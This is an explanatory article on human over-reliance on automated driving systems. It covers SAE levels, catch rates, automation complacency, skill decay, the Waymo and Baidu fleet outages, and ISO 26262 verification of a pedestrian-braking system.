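# Over-reliance on AI decisions in safety-critical systems: error rates, dependency and faults in autonomous driving

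## What it means to rely on an automated driver

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving, under stated conditions, without a person watching the road. Most cars that partly drive themselves have only driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises at all times. People rely on either kind of system when they act as if it will drive correctly. For example, a car owner might glance at a phone on the motorway, or a regulator might permit taxis with empty front seats. Over-reliance means relying on a system more than its performance in the situation warrants.

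When an automated aid is right nearly all the time, people check it less, which leaves them poorly prepared for its rare errors. Psychologists observed this problem in cockpits and control rooms before self-driving cars existed.

### One hazard, two cars

Suppose a road crew has closed two lanes of a freeway with cones, and a car under automated control is heading for a gap between the cones. In one version, the car is a private Tesla running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. The person behind the wheel can see the cones and reach the brake pedal. If they are looking, they have perhaps a few seconds to notice that the car is not slowing and take over.

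In the other version, the car is a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and nobody sits in the driver's seat. The passenger in the back may well see the cones, but has no duty to watch and no pedals within reach. Remote staff can advise the car when it sends them a request, but it may not send one if the software has not detected the error.

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5, 2026, without injuries or collisions. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. An officer who had not been assigned to supervise the car swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

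The US road-safety regulator NHTSA has examined nine Tesla crashes in an inquiry into how FSD, a supervised system, performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the agency found that FSD did not detect the poor visibility and alerted drivers only just before impact. The drivers were in a position to catch the error, but they would have had to notice it without being prompted.

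### Who watches the road, and who takes over

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts it into six levels, from 0 to 5. To understand reliance, readers need to know only who watches the road while a feature is on and who is the fallback, meaning whoever takes over the driving or brings the car to a safe stop when the feature cannot go on. SAE International's early summary table, *Automated Driving*, has a separate column for each of these roles.

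| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 (up to driver assistance) | Human driver | Human driver |
| 3 (conditional automation) | ADS | A person in the car, who must respond when alerted |
| 4 (high automation) | ADS | ADS, within the conditions its engineers designed it for |
| 5 (full automation) | ADS | ADS, wherever a human could drive |

A level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. The levels describe expected roles, so a car operating at Level 2 has a driver who is supposed to watch the road but may not be doing so. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it".

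Level 3 is awkward because the person may look away, but not fall asleep or climb into the back. Under Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the person must stay receptive to requests to intervene and to vehicle failures, respond in time, and decide whether and how to bring the car to a safe state. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a system that alerts the driver to resume driving in a snowstorm. All of this depends on the alert. In *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, Merat and Louw (2020) use the term "silent" failure for automation that stops working without a warning, for example because the lane markings it was following have disappeared. Without a warning, a Level 3 user who is reading has no cue to look up.

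### Design domains and safe stops

The operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Mercedes' Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, was authorised only for certain roads in California and Nevada, Land Line notes. A Level 4 system is Level 4 only within its operational design domain, and the area where it may drive can shrink suddenly. After the November incidents, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The company then withdrew them from freeways in every market but kept them running on surface streets, Potter reports.

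A domain is also a coarse description. For example, "freeways in dry weather" covers the same road before and after a crew rearranges its lanes.

When a car cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. At Levels 4 and 5, the ADS must do this without human help. *Dynamic driving task fallback* in the CCAM Taxonomy, an EU-funded glossary that follows the SAE text, adds that a system that can do this in only some of the situations that require it does not qualify as Level 4.

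What counts as minimal risk is less clear. SAE International lets it vary with the type of failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an essay arguing that this makes the definition circular. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can still reach, a system that can only stop in its lane always reaches it and would therefore be Level 4. But a system that stops in its lane when the driver does not respond is the standard example of Level 3, so Level 3 would cease to exist.

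The essay fixes this by splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best state the ADS can reach given its own limits and those of the car and the road. The expected condition takes into account only the limits of the car and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions are a stop in the lane with the hazard lights on, because no driver could do better. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, the car may be unable to tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, so the ADS has failed.

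The essay concedes the objection that the line between the ADS and the rest of the car is hard to draw, since a brake actuator could fall on either side. The expected condition is still the better one to hold developers to, because they cannot meet it by building a less capable system.

Neither version helps when the software does not detect its own error. If a taxi's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake will not trigger a stop.

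### Where the software goes wrong

Engineers commonly divide driving software into four stages.

Perception turns data from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surrounding lanes, signs and objects, including the objects' positions and speeds. It can miss an object, misplace or misidentify it, or detect one that does not exist, which can make a car brake unnecessarily. NHTSA's Tesla cases include several perception errors. Land Line reports that FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

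Prediction estimates where each of those objects will be over the next few seconds. The software may locate a cyclist to within centimetres and still predict that he will ride straight on when he is about to turn.

Planning selects a path and a speed, weighing progress against traffic rules and the risk of collision. It can go wrong even when the software has perceived the scene and forecast what will happen correctly. For example, the software might locate every traffic cone correctly and still choose a path that runs between them.

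Control converts the planned path into steering angles and brake pressure. In a control fault, the plan is sound but the car fails to follow it, braking too late on a wet surface or running wide in a bend.

Errors carry down this chain, since the planner cannot avoid a pedestrian that the perception stage did not detect. That makes them hard to diagnose from outside. If a car tries to pass a police traffic break, its software might have missed the patrol cars' lights, mispredicted where those cars would go next, or put too little weight on the rule against passing them. A video of the event will not show which. Some developers train a single neural network to turn camera images into driving commands, and for their systems the four stages are more a way of classifying errors than a description of the code.

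The stage also affects how soon a person could catch the mistake. A driver feels the steering wheel lurch, but when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the first sign of trouble is that it does not slow down.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In a 1997 review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four concepts. *Use* is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Trust, workload and risk influence it, but people differ so much that it is hard to predict. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain.

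Disuse often starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley attribute many of these to designers who forget how rare real hazards are. In a hypothetical example, one in every 10,000 situations that a collision warning assesses is a real hazard. The warning sounds for 99 percent of real hazards and 1 percent of harmless situations. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false, so it is understandable if a driver switches the warning off.

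Many arguments about crashes are about whether the failure was misuse, which puts the fault with the driver, or abuse, which puts it with the manufacturer. Parasuraman and Riley hold that abuse promotes misuse, and driver assistance is a fair test of that claim. As software takes over steering and speed, the driver goes from controlling the car to monitoring it, and Merat and Louw point out that people are not especially good at monitoring. A driver who stops watching has misused the system, but the designers may also have given that driver a job that few people could do for long.

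### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely because it has usually worked. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention.

Automation bias is a problem of judgment in which a person, despite other available evidence, follows a machine's output or fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when a supervising driver does not brake for a stopped truck because no alert has sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's directive without checking it or despite contrary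 signs, as when a driver approves a lane change that the car proposes even though a motorcycle is plainly visible in the mirror.

Researchers do not use these terms uniformly. Skitka counts both kinds of error as automation bias, while Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The overlap causes little confusion if complacency refers to where a person's attention is, and omission and commission refer to what the person then fails to do or does. A complacent driver can go years without either kind of error if the car makes no mistake that needs catching.

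People can over-rely on a machine without having great faith in it. In Skitka's simulator experiment, an automated aid prompted students about 94 of 100 events and gave no prompt for the other six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, even though the aided group thought the aid was less reliable than it was. Over all 100 events, the aided group still responded correctly more often, to about 89 events compared with 84.

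### Four possible checks

Four kinds of check can prevent a driving error from causing a crash. The first is the owner, who supervises from the driver's seat. Another is the test driver, a trained employee who rides in a test vehicle and should intervene when the automation makes a mistake. Waymo kept test drivers behind the wheel for its freeway testing after it withdrew the driverless rides.

A third group, remote staff, either advise a vehicle that keeps driving itself (remote assistance) or control it directly (remote driving). The car industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026) describes remote assistance as an important support for Level 4 and 5 vehicles and has issued guidance on training the people who provide it.

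The last is a second automated system, such as automatic emergency braking. SAE International leaves emergency braking out of its levels because such braking intervenes only for a moment, but it treats collision avoidance as part of the ADS at Levels 3 to 5. So in a driverless car, the second system may share sensors or code with the one it is supposed to check.

The key measure of any such check is its catch rate, the share of the system's errors that it corrects before they cause harm. If a driver's catch rate falls from 99 to 95 percent, five times as many errors get through, even if the software stays the same.

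### How many cars drive this way

Supervised driving systems are now common. Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2026. The company had about 1.75 million paying Full Self-Driving (FSD) customers worldwide, and more than 75 percent of its new deliveries in North America had FSD, up from 55 percent a quarter earlier. FSD was available in nine EU countries, where more than 100,000 customers had driven over 160 million kilometres with it.

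Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) cites a ministry figure from July 2026 of 70.5 percent for the penetration rate of Level 2 systems in passenger vehicles. In the car trade, "penetration rate" normally refers to new cars sold, so the share of all cars on Chinese roads with these systems is probably much lower.

Driverless cars are far fewer, though their use is growing fast. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to the news site Semafor, cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Potter reports that they served 15 metropolitan areas by November. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day.

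Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's paid rides across the United States rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026. According to the same outlet's figures, Uber's drivers complete that many trips in under half an hour. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid robotaxi services outside the United States.

Tesla's paying FSD customers thus outnumber Waymo's cars by more than 400 to one. A taxi spends many more hours a day on the road than a private car, so the gap in distance driven must be narrower. But most automated driving today still depends on the owner in the driver's seat to catch the system's mistakes.

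## How dependence raises the cost of a failure

An attentive owner can make a poor system safe, and an owner who has stopped looking can make a good one dangerous. The risk therefore depends on how often the system errs and on how many of its errors somebody catches:

uncaught errors per mile = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Multiplying this by the miles driven gives the number of uncaught errors. Multiplying again by their average severity gives the expected harm.

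Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one error every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 99 percent of these errors, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. The manufacturer then improves the software until it makes only one error every 10,000 miles, but drivers now see so few errors that they relax and catch only 80 percent. One error now gets through every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the improvement.

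These figures are illustrative, but in general an improved system is safer per mile only if its error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises. In the example, errors became ten times rarer, so the missed share could have grown from 1 to 10 percent without increasing the number of missed errors per mile, but it grew to 20 percent.

A system that works well also attracts more use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, yet accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company put more of them on the road. Some Waymo rides replaced trips with human drivers, who also crash, so the streets did not necessarily become more dangerous. But any remaining software flaw now has more opportunities to cause harm.

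Complacency is one reason people catch a smaller share of a machine's errors as it improves. Even a person who is paying attention may have lost the skill to step in, or may not know enough about the situation when the machine fails. There may also be no backup left to use.

### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and cockpits, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode operators' skills. Designers automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. A takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs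 more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of her day had learned by running the plant by hand, and that their successors would not have this experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems, in which operators rarely step in, may need the most spending on training. Drivers could lose experience in the same way. Most people who supervise a self-steering car today drove for years without one, but someone who learns to drive in such a car will have less manual driving experience to draw on.

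Airlines faced this problem decades before carmakers did. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct slope was out of service, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The pilot came in too high and, while correcting this, unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode that no longer held the aircraft's speed. The speed fell to about 103 knots, 34 below the target. The crew tried to abort the landing too late, and three passengers died.

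The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the crew mismanaged the approach and failed to monitor the airspeed. It also criticised the airline's policy of using all available automation. The board judged that the pilot would probably have noticed the loss of speed and added power if training had included more manual flying. It also blamed the complexity of the autothrottle and Boeing's documentation of it, so lack of practice was one of several causes.

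*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested which skills 16 airline pilots had kept by having them fly a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If drivers are similar, they will still be able to steer after years of supervising automation, but they may be slower to notice when they need to.

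### Experienced doctors without their AI tool

Some evidence comes from everyday medical work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp-detection tool at the end of 2021. After that, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow for the time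 doctors needed to get used to the tool.

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

This was an observational study. The centres used the tool on randomly assigned days, but the main comparison is between an earlier and a later period, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), warned that the extra workload might have caused the decline. The decline remained after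 Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not adjust for workload.

Budzyń and colleagues also found that with the AI tool switched on, the doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. They suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the unaided groups had already come to depend on it. But the result is hard to interpret, because busier doctors or a different mix of patients could also have lowered the detection rate both with and without AI.

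Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues use this point to argue against ordinary drift in the doctors' abilities as the explanation. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the tool was off. Rogelberg (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and attributed it partly to over-reliance. If he is right, the doctors may have lost the habit of looking carefully more than the ability to see, and a habit might come back faster.

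The number of advanced adenomas found per examination, meanwhile, hardly changed. The study is a good reason to run the randomised crossover trials its researchers ask for, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose by using an AI tool.

### More automation, worse recovery

People can also perform badly after a failure without having lost any skill. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of the work, and when it makes decisions instead of only supplying information.

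More automation tended to reduce workload, and it improved performance as long as it worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and knew less about what was going on. This harm was most likely to appear once the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In a car, that is the difference between a blind-spot warning light and a system that decides when to change lanes.

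Experiments like these are usually too short for skills to decay. A more likely explanation is that people who have not been making the decisions lack the information they need when they have to make one. For example, a driver whose car has just chosen to overtake may have to check what is in the next lane, which they would already know if they had made the choice themselves.

### When the alternatives disappear

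Organisations also stop paying for the people and equipment that automation replaced. A robotaxi company removes the test driver and may later leave out the steering wheel. These savings are attractive because the fallback is rarely needed, but the next failure will do more damage without it.

A whole city can also become dependent on automated driving. A rider whose robotaxi does not arrive today can book a human driver. After ten years of cheap robotaxis, there might be far fewer human drivers to book, and many households might have sold their cars.

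Dependence would also make it harder for regulators to act. California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways in November 2026 inconvenienced the public little, since people had other ways to make the same trips. If a city relied on one fleet to get its nurses to work, officials would hesitate to take the fleet off the road even with good evidence of a fault. No city is that dependent yet, so this concern is based on reasoning rather than data.

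### One fault in every car

Human drivers mostly make mistakes for their own separate reasons. One is tired, and another is reading a message. Cars that run the same software share its flaws, which exposes them to common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components or vehicles fail together so that they cannot back each other up. (Sensors within a single car can fail together too.)

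In three Waymo recalls, a few cars had failed, but thousands had the same fault because they shared software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025, after some passed school buses with flashing red lights, and another of nearly 3,900 in June 2026, after some failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. The Los Angeles Times mentions a further recall of more than 3,000 cars because of software that led some of them to drive into standing water.

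Faults like these usually appear in one car at a time, for example when a car meets a school bus. A fleet fails all at once when an event such as a storm, a power cut or a lost data connection triggers the same weakness in many cars within an hour.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether cars fail independently or together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any given day. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day and a tow truck collects it. If every stall has the same cause, all 1,000 cars stop on the same day, once every 1,000 days on average. The long-run number of stalls per year is the same in both cases. The formula above can distinguish them only if the severity and the catch rate depend on how many cars fail together.

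Shared software does have one clear advantage, which is that a single update can fix every car.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections.

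Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and the car waits for their answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

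Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the December 20 power outage in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable problems. At about 3 pm the company began recalling cars to their depot because its own facilities were losing power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests to staff for confirmation rose well above the usual volume. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

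Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car, which matches the remaining 4 percent. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stops rather than cars.

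Waymo points out that not all of the 1,593 stops happened at dark signals and that some were due to ordinary congestion. This is a fair objection to using the total to measure blocked streets. A better measure would be how long disabled cars obstructed traffic, but Waymo's representatives declined to disclose this at a city hearing on March 2, 2026.

According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

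City staff also had trouble getting help from the company. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one wait lasted 53 minutes. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline, so the overload weakened the hotline as a second safeguard. Gioino (2026) reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* that Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that police and fire crews were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars.

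Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company mainly lacked people to answer the cars' requests. Still, Waymo had designed the software to wait indefinitely for an answer, which made the shortage much more disruptive.

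According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may struggle to clear such a jam, because certain cars have to move before others can.

### How a queue forms

Remote staff can quickly fall behind when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars request help at the same moment, 70 people are on duty, and each request takes one minute. The staff clear 70 requests a minute, so they need about 14 minutes to clear them all. The average car waits about seven minutes and may be blocking a junction during that time.

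On an ordinary day, if each car sends one request an hour, the same team receives about 17 requests per minute, and three-quarters of its staff are free at any moment.

A long power cut is worse than a single burst of requests, because a car that has been helped will soon reach another dark signal and need help again. Suppose each car drives for ten minutes between requests. The staff can release 70 cars a minute, so at most 700 of the 1,000 cars are driving at any time and at least 300 are standing still. The queue will not clear until the power returns or the company takes cars off the road. Waymo would not tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures.

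Preventing requests, as Waymo's main changes do, is more effective than shortening answers or adding staff, though these would also help. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so it can respond sooner. Waymo told the city that it had trained its hotline dispatchers better and now sorts operational problems by priority.

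These changes deal with blackouts, but the next disruption may have a different cause. On July 4, 2026, other robotaxis in San Francisco lined up behind a disabled Waymo car instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers queued behind the robotaxis until they realised they had to overtake. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

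Koopman argues that regulators should now ask for proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (both quoted in Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). An earthquake would be a harder test than the December power cut because it could damage roads, traffic signals and phone networks at once, when ambulances most needed clear streets.

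### A fleet stops in Wuhan

In a comparable failure on March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026), and later attributed the disruption to a suspected system failure.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) cites media reports that the outage affected at least 100 cars. One passenger's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his calls. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Police said nobody was injured, though online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the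 stationary cars.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system, not the driving software. Baidu had given no public explanation when Wang's article appeared, so this is an informed guess. If Zhu is right, the connection itself failed in Wuhan, unlike in San Francisco, where it worked but there were too few people to answer.

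The cars in both cities stopped when they could not continue. Stopping in the lane may be the least bad option for one car in flowing traffic, but a hundred cars stopping at once block the routes that rescuers and tow trucks need. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

China then suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles, as Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports. The suspension also affected Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide, whose cars had not stalled.

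### When dependence still pays

Depending on a machine can still be the safer choice, because the catch rate cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage that inattention can do. In the example at the start, the older system and its alert drivers let through one error every 100,000 miles. A system that errs less often than that is safer per mile even if its driver is asleep, provided its errors are no more severe. Developers of driverless taxis are counting on this. Potter notes Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but such comparisons need careful checking.

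People can also do better overall with an automated aid while getting worse at handling its failures, as Skitka's students did. The colonoscopy figures allow a rough estimate of this trade-off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors who are used to AI do 6 points worse without it, as the Polish data suggest, their overall detection rate rises only if the tool is on for more than about 43 percent of examinations. But if the unaided doctors in those trials had already declined by 6 points, the tool's gain over the original standard is only 2.1 points, and it has to be on for more than about 74 percent. These percentages are only a guide, because the calculation combines different studies and takes the Polish decline at face value. Still, a hospital that uses such a tool only occasionally could end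 up with a lower detection rate than one that never bought it.

According to a comment on the study, collected by the Science Media Centre (2025), some people may not care about lost skills if doctors find more cancers, but an unsupervised AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

The case for depending on automated driving is most convincing for errors that affect one car at a time, because they happen often enough for their rate to be measured. Fleet-wide failures are rare, so a company can build up an excellent average safety record before it has one. By December 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver and had coped with smaller power outages, but the company could not tell from that record what would happen when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power.

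## Verifying the components before deployment

Before a company has a fleet whose record it can study, it needs evidence that its cars will stop for pedestrians. Engineers get this evidence by dividing the car into functions, working out what harm each one's failure could cause, and testing the parts against written requirements. Emergency braking for pedestrians is a good example because one research project has published every step.

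*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. SMIRK's operational design domain is an otherwise empty country road with at most one pedestrian, in clear daylight, at a top speed of 70 km/h. Even so, the safety case, a structured argument that the system's learned component is acceptably safe, draws on 34 items of evidence and documentation.

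SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates how soon the car would hit it. If the time is less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, checks whether the image resembles the training images. A set of simple rules then rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes as hard as it can.

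### Rating the hazard

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers list the possible malfunctions and the driving situations in which each could hurt someone, then give every combination three scores. Severity, from 0 to 3, measures how badly people could be hurt. Exposure, from 0 to 4, measures how often the car is in that situation. Controllability, from 0 to 3, measures how hard it is for the driver to avoid the harm, with 3 meaning difficult or impossible.

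The sum of the scores determines the automotive safety integrity level, from A to D. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the highest possible sum, 10, gives level D, which has the strictest requirements. A sum of 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower sums, ordinary quality management is enough.

Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can brake. They rated ghost braking as severe and very hard to control, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

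Suppose a missed pedestrian scores 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 1 for controllability. The sum is 8, so the function needs level B. If nobody is in the driver's seat, controllability becomes 3 and the function needs level D, although the camera, the software and the road are the same.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) points out that when a company adds automated driving to an existing vehicle, the older parts that the automated system relies on must meet stricter requirements than their designers planned for. Engineers have to analyse those parts again.

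The controllability score is in effect an early guess at how often the driver will catch the system's errors. *On the Application of ISO 26262* describes the assumed driver as an average person in suitable condition with standard training. A driver who has stopped watching does not fit this description, as the inattentive test driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018 showed. If owners come to rely on the braking system, its hazards become harder to control, and a part built to level B may need to meet level D.

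Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf argue in *Considering human/machine interactions* that if safety depends on a person behaving in a certain way, designers must find out whether people can. Their example is the vigilance Tesla's Autopilot requires of its driver. They also cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover from a highly automated car. SMIRK starts checking for a pedestrian less than four seconds before impact, so a driver who looks up only when the car should have braked will probably be too late.

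For Levels 4 and 5, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes replacing the driver's reaction with two measures: the system's ability to fall back to a safe state, and how well people outside the car can predict what it will do. The safety analysis would no longer assume a driver who isn't there, but it would include pedestrians, and somebody would have to check how well they predict the car's behavior.

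### Down one side of the V and up the other

Engineers usually draw the next steps as a V. Down the left side, they break a goal for the whole vehicle into requirements for systems and then for components, which they build at the bottom. Up the right side, they test the components, then the assembled systems, then the vehicle, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues split this into two requirements for the camera software. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to impact (the "if"), and it must reject images that do not resemble its training data (the "only if"). Their numerical targets include missing a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7 percent of images and processing at least ten images a second.

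ISO 26262 sets target rates for random hardware failures. Those that would violate a level D safety goal should happen less than once in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take about seven years to accumulate that many hours. Engineers can estimate such rates because they have failure data for chips, connectors and sensors.

Software errors, by contrast, appear whenever the right conditions occur rather than at random, so the standard prescribes methods of designing, reviewing and testing software instead of a failure rate. Neural networks do not fit this approach well, because a reviewer cannot read through millions of learned numbers and find the ones that make the network miss a cyclist.

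### Failing without being broken

A network can miss a pedestrian even when the camera works and the program runs as its developers intended. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) notes that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 addresses only electrical and electronic failures, so it does not cover such errors. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), the need for a second approach emerged while the industry was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018.

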